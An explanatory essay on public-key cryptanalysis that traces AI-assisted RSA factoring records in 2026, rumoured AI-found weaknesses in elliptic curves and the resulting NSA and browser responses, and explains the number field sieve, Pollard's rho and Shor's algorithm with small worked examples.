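In early 2020 a team including Emmanuel Thomé and Nadia Heninger factored an 829-bit number from a list of challenges RSA Laboratories published in the 1990s. They used CADO-NFS, free software developed at the French research institute INRIA. According to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), the work would have taken one core of a server processor 2,700 years, 2,450 for sieving and 250 for linear algebra. The team ran it on tens of thousands of machines over a few months. Heninger said in *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) that cryptographers need such records regularly to keep their recommended key lengths up to date.

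The record stood until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored an 862-bit number called RSA-260. Lu announced this by posting a 130-digit factor on X, which anyone could check with a single division, and at first gave no serious explanation of his method. He can't have found the factor by trying primes at random, as Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* guessed, because there are about 10^127 primes of that length. The article also guessed that he hadn't used AI, and it quotes Thomé's estimate that factoring the number should take roughly three times as much computation as the 2020 record, close to the formula's 2.6.

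Lu published the details six days after finding the factors, and kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* summarises them on the Czech site Root.cz. Lu used the number field sieve and a heavily optimised version of CADO-NFS running on graphics processors (GPUs). Choosing the polynomial took 643 GPU-days, sieving 3,813 and linear algebra 467. Sieving produced 13.85 billion relations, 8.3 billion of them distinct, which the software reduced to a table of 656 million rows. The main calculation took about two weeks, and Lu valued the computing time at about $414,000.

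Sixteen days after Lu's result, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) gives the two factors and says only that he found them with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Eisele (2026) estimates that the work took about 30 GPU-years over ten days.

| Number | Hardware | Computation | Time taken | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
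| 829 bits, 2020 | tens of thousands of machines | 2,700 core-years | a few months | not given | *RSA-250 Factored* |
| 862 bits, September 2026 | GPU clusters | 13.4 GPU-years | about two weeks | $414,000 | kjfriedo |
| 896 bits, September 2026 | GPUs | 30 GPU-years | ten days | about $930,000 at Lu's prices | Eisele |

AI helped with the engineering for both 2026 records but did not find a better algorithm. Cognition's Devin coding agents helped Lu write and optimise the GPU code, tune its settings and organise the runs. Lu estimated that this engineering made sieving about ten times cheaper than with the best publicly known implementation. Claude did similar work for Weis, adapting existing factoring software to GPUs.

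The hardware's contribution is easier to measure. By the formula, the 862-bit number would have taken about 7,000 core-years on the processors from 2020, so each of Lu's GPUs did the work of roughly 500 cores. That ratio reflects both the chip and the code written for it, and nobody has reported a comparable effort without AI agents, so we can't tell how much the agents added. The computations finished quickly because they used many GPUs, about 350 on average for Lu and 1,100 for Weis. The agents probably helped mainly by saving months of specialist programming, which matters to an attacker because GPUs are easy to rent but few people can rewrite a number field sieve.

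### What the reference budget could factor

*New RSA number factored* rates an 862-bit key at 74 bits of security. At 10^21 operations a second, 2^74 operations would take 19 seconds, but factoring the key would take longer. About 505,000 H100 chips have a combined advertised speed of 10^21 operations a second. If Lu's GPUs were similar to H100s, his calculation would take that many chips about 14 minutes, because each step of the sieve takes many simple operations and GPUs again fall far short of their advertised speed.

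The GPU measurements give a more realistic basis for estimating the work needed for larger keys. A 1,024-bit key should take about 900 GPU-years to factor, 30 times Weis's figure. With the reference budget, that would take about 16 hours, and at Lu's prices it would cost about $28 million. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports Weis as saying that many organisations with data-centre GPUs could now attack keys of this length. Ivezic still considers 2,048-bit keys out of reach of ordinary computers.

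Factoring a 2,048-bit RSA key should take about 10^12 GPU-years. The machines in the reference budget would need around two million years, and all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 50,000 years. Mass_Driver's imagined machine would take about 200 years. By this measure, 2,048-bit RSA is much more vulnerable to processing power than AES-128, which the same machine would need more than half a million years to break.

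If the world's stock of AI chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would take about nine years from the end of 2025 before all of them together could factor one 2,048-bit key in a year. That calculation assumes the work divides evenly among the chips, but the linear algebra doesn't divide that way. The number of rows in the table grows roughly as the square root of the total amount of computation, which implies about 200 trillion rows for a 2,048-bit key. Just storing the table would take around 180 petabytes, more than the memory of two million H100s with 80 gigabytes each, and all of those chips would have to exchange data at every multiplication. An attacker with enough chips for the sieving might still be unable to finish the linear algebra.

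### Google DeepMind and 1,024-bit keys

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with human cryptographers, had found two ways to attack 1,024-bit RSA with fewer resources. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, describes one as a way to forge signatures and the other as a way to factor keys. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

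An attacker can sometimes forge an RSA signature without the secret key, because RSA signatures can be multiplied together. The signature on 6 is the signature on 2 times the signature on 3, so anyone who has the signatures on 2 and 3 can produce the one on 6. To prevent this, signing software normally hashes the message and pads it into a long number with a fixed format, which makes it very hard to find messages whose numbers multiply together in a useful way. The DeepMind attack works against some of the older formats.

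Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that one forgery requires four billion queries. If each query is a request for a signature, a device that signs a thousand times a second would need 46 days to answer them. An eavesdropper with only a recording couldn't mount such an attack, and the device's owner would have a good chance of noticing it.

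A few weeks before the DeepMind announcement, *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* (Ferreira, 2026) reported an attack on RSA without padding and named privacy services run by Apple and Cloudflare as possible targets. To protect their users' anonymity, some services of this type sign numbers they can't read, so they can't check whether a number has the right format. Ferreira judged the attack not very practical yet.

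DeepMind's other result concerns factoring keys in bulk. Each RSA key contains a different number, so an attacker who has factored one normally has to start again on the next, but some of the work can carry over. In base 11, 1,517 (37 × 41) gives the polynomial x³ + x² + 5x + 10, which differs from the one for 1,411. The sieve also tests a second value, a − 11b, which is the same for both numbers, so an attacker who wants to factor both needs to sieve those values only once. Don Coppersmith described this kind of reuse in 1993.

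Antipov reports that DeepMind cut the computation by a factor of 3.5. That lowers the security level by less than two bits, about what an attacker would gain by waiting a year for the world's supply of AI chips to grow. The reduction matters for 1,024-bit keys because factoring them was already close to affordable.

### One calculation against many connections

Sharing work helps an attacker far more against Diffie-Hellman key exchange. In the earlier example, the browser and server used the prime 29 and powers of 2. Real servers also need a prime, and for years a great many of them used the same few because finding good ones takes some effort and sharing them seemed harmless.

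An attacker can prepare for every connection that uses 29 by working out which powers of 2 leave the small primes as remainders when divided by 29. The exponents are 1 for 2, 5 for 3, 22 for 5 and 12 for 7. Once the attacker has this list, finding each new secret takes only a few steps. Suppose a browser sends 11. The attacker multiplies it by small powers of 2 until the remainder splits into primes from the list. Multiplying by 4 gives 44, which leaves a remainder of 15, or 3 × 5. The exponent for 15 is 5 + 22 = 27, and subtracting 2 to undo the multiplication by 4 gives the browser's secret, 25.

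A version of the number field sieve does the same for primes hundreds of digits long. Polynomial selection, sieving and linear algebra depend only on the prime, and a much shorter calculation then recovers the secret for each connection. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, a 2015 paper by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues usually known as the Logjam paper, demonstrated this on 512-bit primes, which many servers still accepted because of American export rules from the 1990s. An attacker between a browser and such a server could trick them into using one. After a week of calculation on a cluster for a particular prime, the researchers could break each connection that used it in about a minute. Among the popular websites that still accepted such primes, 82% used the same one.

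They didn't have the computing power to repeat this for a 1,024-bit prime but thought that a government could. They estimated that preparing for a single widely used prime would let an eavesdropper read traffic to 18% of the million most popular secure websites, and that preparing for a second would let one read traffic on two-thirds of a common type of virtual private network. Reading millions of messages could justify a calculation far too large to be worth doing for one. Browser makers responded by rejecting short primes, and most web connections moved to elliptic curves.

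### The forecast for RSA-129

All these cost estimates assume that the number field sieve remains the best available method, and a similar assumption has failed badly before. In August 1977, Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* introduced RSA to the public with a message encrypted under a 129-digit key. Rivest estimated that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years. About 600 volunteers with 1,600 machines factored the key in 1993 and 1994, revealing the message "The magic words are squeamish ossifrage". Sieving took six months, and a supercomputer handled the linear algebra.

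Most of the error disappeared before computers had become much faster, although people often cite this as a story about the growth of computing power. In February 1978 Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published their own paper on RSA, which estimated factoring times using a newer method by Richard Schroeppel. Their formula implies about 20,000 years for a 129-digit number on a machine doing a million operations a second. The better method had cut the estimate by a factor of about two trillion in six months. The rest of the reduction came from Pomerance's quadratic sieve, faster machines and the volunteers.

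The number field sieve was another large improvement. According to the standard formulas for the two methods, it needs about 800 million times less computation than the quadratic sieve to factor a 2,048-bit key. No comparable improvement for general numbers has been published since the early 1990s, which is some evidence that there isn't an easy one. That evidence is weaker now that AI systems are solving problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

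The next improvement could be less dramatic and still matter. Numbers with certain special forms, such as one less than a power of two, are easier to factor, and the 1.923 in the formula falls to about 1.526 for them. If an AI found a way to factor ordinary RSA numbers as easily, a 2,048-bit key would take about 57,000 GPU-years by the formula, or six weeks on the reference budget instead of two million years. A method whose computation grew only as a modest power of the key's length, as Shor's algorithm does on a quantum computer, could make RSA useless at any practical length.

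### The rumour of November 2026

In late 2026 many people believed that something like this had happened. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) traces the rumour from speculation in October to anonymous posts in November, and then to a blog post on 25 November by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas. Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" that Anthropic and OpenAI had one or more "bombshells" relevant to breaking codes. Elon Musk and others spread the story, according to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026), and it turned into a claim about factoring.

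Google added to the confusion on the same day by releasing six mathematics papers written by an AI system called Cogentic, one of them about factoring. The formula for the number field sieve's running time depends on assumptions about how often the values split into small primes. Experience supports these assumptions, but nobody had proved that any method could factor every number that quickly. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* that the best proven result dated from 1992 and was much slower. Cogentic proved the faster rate without the assumptions. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) identifies the papers as a likely source of the rumour. It quotes Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the hardware-wallet company Ledger, who pointed out that the papers contain no faster way to factor and don't affect recommended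 key lengths.

Aaronson soon rejected the claim that a lab had a practical fast factoring method (EconoTimes, *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method*, 2026). He said the result he knew about posed no imminent danger to any system in use. A US government source called Anthropic's work theoretical (Constantin, *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*, 2026). By 3 December, Antipov was calling the affair a worldwide false alarm (*Ложная тревога мирового масштаба. Anthropic заставила специалистов готовиться к краху RSA-2048*, 2026).

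As far as public evidence shows, the story that AI had broken 2,048-bit RSA was false. Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement in December does not rule out an undisclosed weakness in RSA. But a lab that could factor 2,048-bit keys could easily prove it. The list that supplied Lu's and Weis's numbers also includes a 2,048-bit number, and nobody has published a factor of it, though doing so would not reveal the method.

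## Elliptic curves and the weaknesses AI models found in 2026

Elliptic-curve cryptography does the same jobs as RSA and Diffie-Hellman with much shorter numbers. Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller proposed it independently in 1985, and it now protects most secure web connections. Cryptographers conventionally rate a 256-bit curve at 128 bits of security, while RSA needs a 3,072-bit key to reach the same level. In December 2026, many of them began to suspect that AI models had lowered that rating, although there was no official statement to that effect.

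### Adding points on a curve

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + 2x + 2. In cryptography, x and y are whole numbers, and the two sides only have to leave the same remainder when divided by a prime. With the prime 17, one solution is x = 5 and y = 1, because 5³ + 2 × 5 + 2 is 137, which leaves a remainder of 1, as does 1². There are 18 solutions with x and y from 0 to 16.

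Any two points have a sum, which is found by drawing a straight line through them to where it meets the curve again, then changing the sign of y. The line through (5, 1) and (6, 3) rises by 2 for each step to the right, so it reaches (10, 11), which is also on the curve. Since −11 and 6 leave the same remainder when divided by 17, the sum is (10, 6). Adding a point to itself uses the tangent instead. When the line doesn't meet the curve again, the sum is an extra element that behaves like zero, which brings the total to 19.

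Repeatedly adding the point G = (5, 1) to itself gives 2G = (6, 3), 3G = (10, 6) and so on through all 18 points, until 19G is zero. A secret key is a number, and the matching public key is that many copies of G added together. A browser with the secret key 12 sends 12G, which is (0, 11), and a server with the secret key 4 sends 4G, which is (3, 1). The browser multiplies the server's point by 12, the server multiplies the browser's point by 4, and both get 48G. This equals 10G, or (7, 11), because 38G is zero.

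An eavesdropper who sees G and (0, 11) has to find the number 12. This is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. Real curves have so many points that counting up from G is hopeless, but the owner of the key can still multiply quickly by doubling. For example, 255 doublings reach 2^255 copies of G.

Ordinary Diffie-Hellman relies on a similar mathematical problem, but an attacker can factor remainders into small primes, which the number field sieve exploits. Points on a curve have no useful equivalent of small primes. *Is elliptic-curve cryptography safe?* (Bernstein, 2025) gives a reason to be careful about such claims. Diffie and Hellman wrote in 1976 that, for well-chosen primes, the best known attack on their system took about as many operations as the square root of the prime, but Maurice Kraitchik had published a much faster method in 1922.

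### Pollard's rho

The standard attack on elliptic curves, which John Pollard devised in 1978, takes about √n steps, where n is the number of points. The attacker adds known multiples of G and the public key, Q, looking for two different combinations that give the same point.

In a small version with Q = (0, 11), the attacker starts at Q and, at each step, adds G if the current point's x-coordinate is even or Q if it is odd.

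| Point | How the attacker reached it | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 11) | Q | add G |
| (16, 4) | G + Q | add G |
| (9, 1) | 2G + Q | add Q |
| (0, 6) | 2G + 2Q | add G |
| (13, 7) | 3G + 2Q | add Q |
| (5, 1) | 3G + 3Q | add Q |
| (16, 4) | 3G + 4Q | |

The point (16, 4) has come up twice, as G + Q and as 3G + 4Q, so the difference between them, 2G + 3Q, must be zero. If Q is k copies of G, then 2 + 3k is a multiple of 19, and the only k below 19 that works is 12. (From here the walk would repeat the same loop for ever. A drawing of the path, with a tail leading into a loop, looks like the Greek letter ρ, which gives the method its name.)

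Repeats arrive early for the same reason that hash collisions do. P-256, the US government's standard 256-bit curve, has about 2^256 points, so the attack takes about 2^128 steps. ECDLP LIVE's *Hall of Fame* lists 2^126 for Ed25519, a signature scheme that uses the other common 256-bit curve, Curve25519, and 2^192 for the 384-bit curve P-384. At 10^21 steps a second, breaking P-256 would take about 11 billion years. Each step adds points on the curve, which takes an ordinary processor hundreds or thousands of simple operations.

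The attack can be split efficiently among many computers. Each one follows its own path and reports only the rare points that match some pattern, such as a long run of zeros. When two paths meet they stay together, so both computers eventually report the same point and the attacker learns of the collision. A million computers in different places could therefore do this almost a million times faster than one, as with a brute-force search. Enough processing power would make the attack succeed, but it takes 2^128 steps, which is more than anyone can run.

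### The largest cases solved in public

Nobody has come close to that. In 2009 researchers in Lausanne solved a 112-bit case in about six months on a cluster of some 200 PlayStation 3 consoles. In 2016 a team that included Bernstein and Tanja Lange used up to 576 reprogrammable chips to solve a 117-bit case on a different type of curve.

In 2024 a programmer known as RetiredCoder used a larger computation to recover a key on the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses. The key was part of a public puzzle and was known to lie in a range of about 2^129 numbers. Knowing the range cut the search to about 2^65 steps, so the result isn't evidence that ordinary Bitcoin keys are weak.

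A 131-bit challenge that Certicom set in 1997 is still listed as unsolved on ECDLP LIVE. Solving it would take about 2^65 steps, only about three times the number of operations used to find the chosen-prefix collision in SHA-1, so it may remain unsolved more because of money than difficulty. Breaking P-256 would take 2^63 times as many steps as solving the challenge. Before December 2026, the public evidence therefore indicated that breaking 256-bit curves was far beyond any foreseeable amount of hardware.

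### What governments and the companies stated

In a press release on 2 December, the NSA (2026) advised owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that "frontier SI companies" (SI stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's name for AI) had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) reported that the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office had said jointly the same day that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Like many people at first, Otto connected the warning with papers on lattices that Anthropic had published that week.

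On 3 December NIST said it was still confident in its post-quantum algorithms and would soon bring forward the dates for retiring older ones. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the statement named no algorithm and appeared to address only the published lattice work. According to Krajčovič, in *Čo vieme o oslabení eliptických kriviek*, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called the discovery new and valid, said it concerned algorithms in current use, and put it in a different class from Anthropic's lattice papers. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and would not say whether the attack needed a quantum computer.

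On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were "in the underlying mathematics" and unrelated to the lattice papers. The post-quantum standards use different mathematics and do not share these weaknesses.

A weakness in the mathematics affects every correct implementation of an algorithm, so users have to change to longer keys or a different algorithm. If the models had found a programming error instead, vendors could correct it and keep the same algorithm. None of these statements includes the name of the affected algorithm or how much less computation the attack now needs.

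### What unnamed sources told reporters

The first claim about a particular curve came from a single unnamed source. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) added a note on 3 December that a reliable source had just told him P-256 "was broken". Schneier didn't know the details and reminded readers that cryptographers call an algorithm broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can use the attack against a real system. By that definition, the full AES-128 has been broken since 2011, when an attack reduced its security by less than two bits.

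On 7 December the New York Times reported that the weakness lay in elliptic-curve cryptography. According to a summary of the report in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026), Anthropic had known of the weakness since at least October, and OpenAI replicated the finding in November. The newspaper's sources said that the attack is more than theoretical and needs no quantum computer, but affects only a "weaker version" of elliptic-curve cryptography. The companies say in their statement that they found the weaknesses separately, which is consistent with this account if OpenAI worked without seeing Anthropic's method.

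"Weaker version" could mean obsolete short curves, though these would hardly justify the government's haste, or a special family of curves with extra structure. It could also mean 256-bit curves as opposed to 384-bit ones, in which case the weaker version is the one most of the internet uses. Stone (2026) notes in *AI Elliptic Curve Weakness* that the New York Times couldn't determine how severe the weakness was.

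### What Valsorda inferred from the NSA's list

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, had reached a similar conclusion on the first day without inside information. His argument in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) relies on a technical advisory that accompanied the press release. The advisory tells organisations to look for algorithms missing from the NSA's two approved lists, such as elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, the EdDSA signature method, pairing-based cryptography, and some older methods that few systems still use.

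P-256 is on the list of suspects because it is neither P-384 nor P-521. EdDSA usually means Ed25519, which is based on Curve25519. Pairing-based cryptography uses special curves, mostly with groups of about 2^256 points. Their shared size suggested to Valsorda that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The advisory doesn't flag RSA. For organisations that can't yet install post-quantum signatures, the advisory recommends 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 and allows 2,048-bit RSA in older systems.

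Valsorda separately inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers. A better quantum algorithm would threaten systems in use only if someone also had a much better quantum computer, and the government mentioned no such progress. The New York Times's sources later agreed with him on this point.

The inference from the list is weaker. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer, objected that the NSA removed P-256 from its approved algorithms ten years ago, so its absence is weak evidence of a new attack (int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) summarises the exchange). This is a good objection, because an NSA official who knew of no discovery could have written the same list by copying the existing rules. The list's inclusion of EdDSA also supports the objection. NIST's standard for EdDSA includes both Ed25519 and Ed448, and Ed448 uses a curve so large that Pollard's rho would need 2^223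 steps. A list that flags both looks more like a list of unapproved algorithms than a list of weak ones.

Valsorda's stronger evidence is that the NSA changed its policy on hybrid key exchange, which combines a post-quantum method with an elliptic curve so that an attacker has to break both. The NSA had long opposed hybrids, but the advisory permits them. Valsorda takes this as a sign of hurry, because the most widely available post-quantum option is a hybrid of Curve25519 and ML-KEM, NIST's post-quantum key exchange. The change shows urgency but doesn't identify which algorithm is weak.

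Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, gave broader advice. He said Cloudflare had been briefed, and told people to assume that "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" was affected (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Prince knew something that Valsorda didn't, so this deserves some weight. But he was advising people on what to replace, and a move to post-quantum cryptography replaces both anyway. The NSA also recommends 3,072-bit RSA as a temporary substitute, which would be strange if the discovery had put RSA in similar danger.

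### If the exponent fell from a half to a third

By 5 December a more specific rumour was circulating that a new algorithm reduces the security of an n-bit elliptic curve from n/2 bits to n/3, with no change for RSA (Cook, 2026, *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*). Krajčovič calls this Menezes's hypothesis, after the cryptographer Alfred Menezes. Neither company has confirmed it, but it shows how a serious mathematical advance could weaken elliptic curves without making them unusable.

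| Curve | Steps with Pollard's rho | Time at 10^21 steps a second | Steps under the conjecture | Time at 10^21 steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit | 2^128 | 11 billion years | 2^85 | 11 hours |
| 384-bit | 2^192 | 2 × 10^29 years | 2^128 | 11 billion years |

The reference budget of 2^95 operations would then be enough to break around 800 keys on a 256-bit curve. Getting the same 43-bit improvement from hardware would take about 25 years, even if the world's stock of AI chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year. A 384-bit curve would still be as strong as people had thought a 256-bit curve was, and would require only a few times as much computation from an honest user.

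The eleven-hour estimate is too low because it counts each step as one simple operation. If a step took as long as a Bitcoin hash, the roughly half-million H100 chips whose advertised speed adds up to 10^21 operations a second would need nearly 500 years to break one key. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 12 years. An attacker would do far better with chips designed for the purpose. A machine with a hundredth of the Bitcoin network's speed would take about six weeks and use 160 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost roughly $11 million at seven cents a kilowatt-hour. Cook guesses that the energy would cost about $100 million, but has also calculated figures between $10 million and $1 billion. These figures exclude the cost of designing and building the machine.

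On those figures, a wealthy government could attack a few very valuable keys, which would fit the official view that the threat is neither immediate nor widespread. It would also fit a statement by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, as reported by Krajčovič, that "substantial progress" in classical cryptanalysis might have put at least one widely used public-key system within reach of well-resourced states. Mozilla added that nobody had told it the substance of the discovery. But fitting these clues is weak evidence for the conjecture, because anyone inventing a rumour in the first week of December could have started from them.

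The exponent could also leave out other requirements of the attack. In *NIST P-256 has a cube-root ECDL algorithm*, Bernstein describes a cube-root method for P-256 that he and Lange made public in 2012. It finds each key in about 2^85 steps, but the attacker must first take about 2^171 steps to prepare a table of about 2^85 points. The preparation alone is far harder than an ordinary attack on one key, so the method has no practical use. This is why int08h asks what the new attack needs besides a public key. It might need a huge table or many signatures from one device, and either requirement would make it much less dangerous than an attack that needs only the public key.

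Other public results have added to the confusion. Krajčovič distinguishes the secret finding from theoretical papers, published in October and later, that disprove a conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take. Some authors have used those papers to derive algorithms for elliptic curves in which the exponent of the running time grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of the key length, n. In principle, that is a bigger advance than reducing the exponent from n/2 to n/3. But such results describe what happens as keys become extremely long, and the papers don't give the running time of an attack on a 256-bit curve.

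### Whether the NSA already knew

Some people suspect that the AI models rediscovered something the NSA had kept secret. Suspicion of such a secret dates from August 2015, when the agency announced that it would move to post-quantum cryptography and removed P-256 from its approved algorithms. The wording and timing of the announcement puzzled many cryptographers, and *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) examines the theories that followed. Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University, for example, speculated in Threatpost that the NSA might have made progress on the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem itself.

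In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, Wang (2026) gives three reasons to think the NSA already knew of the attack. First, the agency's 2015 list required 192 bits of security from elliptic curves but only 128 from RSA and ordinary Diffie-Hellman. Second, the NSA advised suppliers who hadn't yet adopted elliptic curves not to spend much on doing so. It gave quantum computers as the reason, but those threaten RSA too. Third, in 2026 the agency seemed confident that a discovery only weeks or months old would not soon extend to P-384. Wang thinks the NSA had known for years that the attack doesn't scale that far, and gave up the secret because AI models could now find it.

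Part of this has a more mundane explanation. Before 2015 the NSA had two tiers of algorithms, one for information classified SECRET and a stronger one for TOP SECRET. The new list kept only the stronger tier, so AES-128 was dropped along with P-256, and hardly anyone concludes that the NSA had broken AES-128. The return of RSA at only 128 bits of security is harder to explain this way. The NSA said older systems would stay in use longer than it had planned, which is plausible but not conclusive.

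Whitehouse's description of the finding as new is slight evidence against the theory, because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that works most closely with the NSA. The evidence is weak because an agency with such a secret would be unlikely to admit it, and Soghoian is probably right that only people with access to classified information can say whether the theory is true. If Wang is right, intelligence agencies may have been able to decrypt selected recordings of web traffic and private messages for more than a decade.

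### The response

Browser makers acted within a day of the NSA's warning. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting P-256 keys that belong to certificate authorities, the organisations that sign websites' certificates. Visitors to sites that depend on such a key will see a full-page warning. Google also encourages sites to replace their own P-256 keys and adopt the hybrid of ML-KEM and Curve25519.

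This is better evidence about P-256 than the NSA's list, because it is a new policy with a deadline and it singles out one curve. Sites can satisfy Chrome with a certificate from an authority that uses P-384 or RSA. The choice of keys also makes sense if an attack is possible but expensive. An authority's key stays in use for years, and whoever recovered it could forge a certificate for any website. A browser uses a new secret for each key exchange, so the same effort would expose only one session. (With Pollard's rho, an attacker can reuse some work on keys that share a curve, and 100 of them cost about ten times as much as one. Whether the secret method allows something similar is unknown.)

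Microsoft has set similar deadlines. According to Krajčovič, the Edge browser will apply the March rule to every level of the certificate chain, and Windows will stop trusting root authorities with P-256 keys on 23 February 2027. Mozilla has said it will prefer P-384 to P-256 in connections that don't use hybrid key exchange.

Cryptocurrencies are harder to change, because money belongs to whoever can produce the right signature. Stone reports that the Ethereum Foundation has called the curve BN254 insecure, and describes it as confirmed broken. Ethereum uses BN254 to check certain compact proofs. The curve is pairing-friendly, and this extra structure lets an attacker convert the problem into one where a version of the number field sieve works. Cryptographers had already lowered its security rating to roughly 100 bits after improvements to that method in 2016. The Foundation's verdict is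 therefore little evidence about the security of P-256 or Bitcoin's curve, secp256k1, which lack this structure. No lab or agency has said that secp256k1 is affected.

Justin Drake, a researcher whom Cook quotes, told people holding less than $10 million in Bitcoin that they didn't need to do anything, which suggests that he expects an attack on one key to cost at least that much. Some owners were more cautious, and Tsai quotes a report that four wallets untouched since Bitcoin's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to newer types of address on 3 December. An attacker would start from the public key, which many early addresses display but many newer ones show only as a hash until the owner spends the money.

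The US government has also tried to control further research. *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (Alspach, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the NSA was considering security clearances for people doing such sensitive work, and a rule that companies submit significant findings to the agency first. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's cryptography research had been in a "holding pattern" since October and that Google had largely halted its own in November. Soghoian says the NSA has already shut the work down. According to Tangermann, the agency denies slowing technology down and describes the arrangement as collaboration.

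OpenAI had given its staff similar instructions. int08h quotes a 30 November report that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography, including factoring and discrete logarithms, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Such a pause gives defenders some time to replace P-256 keys, but it doesn't bind researchers in other countries. Schneier expects it to help for a few months, until openly available models can do the same work.

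## Quantum computers and the encryption built to resist them

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a large quantum computer break RSA, Diffie-Hellman and elliptic-curve cryptography. Nobody has yet built such a computer, but the NSA and the browser makers want everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography, which was designed to resist one. The post-quantum standards use different mathematics, against which Shor's algorithm doesn't work.

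### A different kind of machine

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, has a number called an amplitude for each value, and three qubits together have eight amplitudes, one for each string from 000 to 111. Measuring the qubits produces one string at random, with a probability equal to the square of its amplitude, and destroys the other information. Amplitudes can be negative, so two routes to the same string can cancel. A useful quantum algorithm makes the routes to wrong answers cancel and the routes to right answers reinforce each other.

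A quantum computer could apply AES to all 2^128 keys in a single pass, but measuring the result would give one random key, which is no better than guessing. To do better, an algorithm has to make the wrong answers cancel out, and for most problems nobody knows a good way to do that. Cloudflare compares quantum computers to graphics cards, because they excel at a few specific calculations and are much worse than ordinary computers at most everyday tasks.

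Quantum computers able to break encryption would also be slow. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine that would factor a 2,048-bit RSA key in about three days. By the paper's estimate, it would perform about 27,000 of its most demanding logic operations a second, while a phone performs billions of simple operations. The machine would still succeed because Shor's method needs only about seven billion of those demanding operations in total, whereas the number field sieve would need a trillion GPU-years.

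A larger number of ordinary chips can't replace such a machine. It would have 1,433 error-corrected qubits, and a direct simulation would have to track 2^1433 amplitudes.

### Shor's algorithm

Shor's algorithm turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. Pappalardo and colleagues use 77 as an example. The powers of 18 leave remainders of 18, 16, 57 and so on when divided by 77. The 30th power leaves 1, and then the sequence repeats. The 15th power, halfway through, leaves 43. Since 43² leaves the same remainder as 1², 77 divides their difference, 42 × 44, and Euclid's method extracts the factors 7 and 11. The quadratic sieve also factors numbers by finding two squares with the same remainder. Some starting numbers fail, such as 15, whose powers repeat every five steps. Because five is odd, the cycle has no halfway power, and the attacker would have to pick another number.

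For a real RSA key, the sequence is far too long to follow until it repeats. A quantum computer can find the period, which is the sequence's length before it repeats, without stepping through it. In the small example, it starts with equal amplitudes for all the exponents from 0 to 8,191 and calculates the remainder for all of them together. If it then measures the remainder and gets 18, only the exponents that produce 18 are left, which are 1, 31, 61 and so on, each 30 more than the last.

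Measuring the exponent at this point would give just one of these numbers, which reveals nothing about the spacing. The machine instead applies an operation called the quantum Fourier transform, which makes the amplitudes cancel almost everywhere except near multiples of 8,192 ÷ 30, or about 273. A measurement might then give 1,911. An ordinary computer can work out that 1,911/8,192 is very close to 7/30, and that no other fraction with a denominator below 77 is as close, so the period is 30. (A result near 6/30 would look like 1/5 and suggest the wrong period, so the machine sometimes has to run again.)

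The number of steps in a quantum attack on RSA grows roughly as the cube of the key's length. Doubling the key's length makes the attack only about eight times longer, so RSA users can't protect themselves by choosing longer keys.

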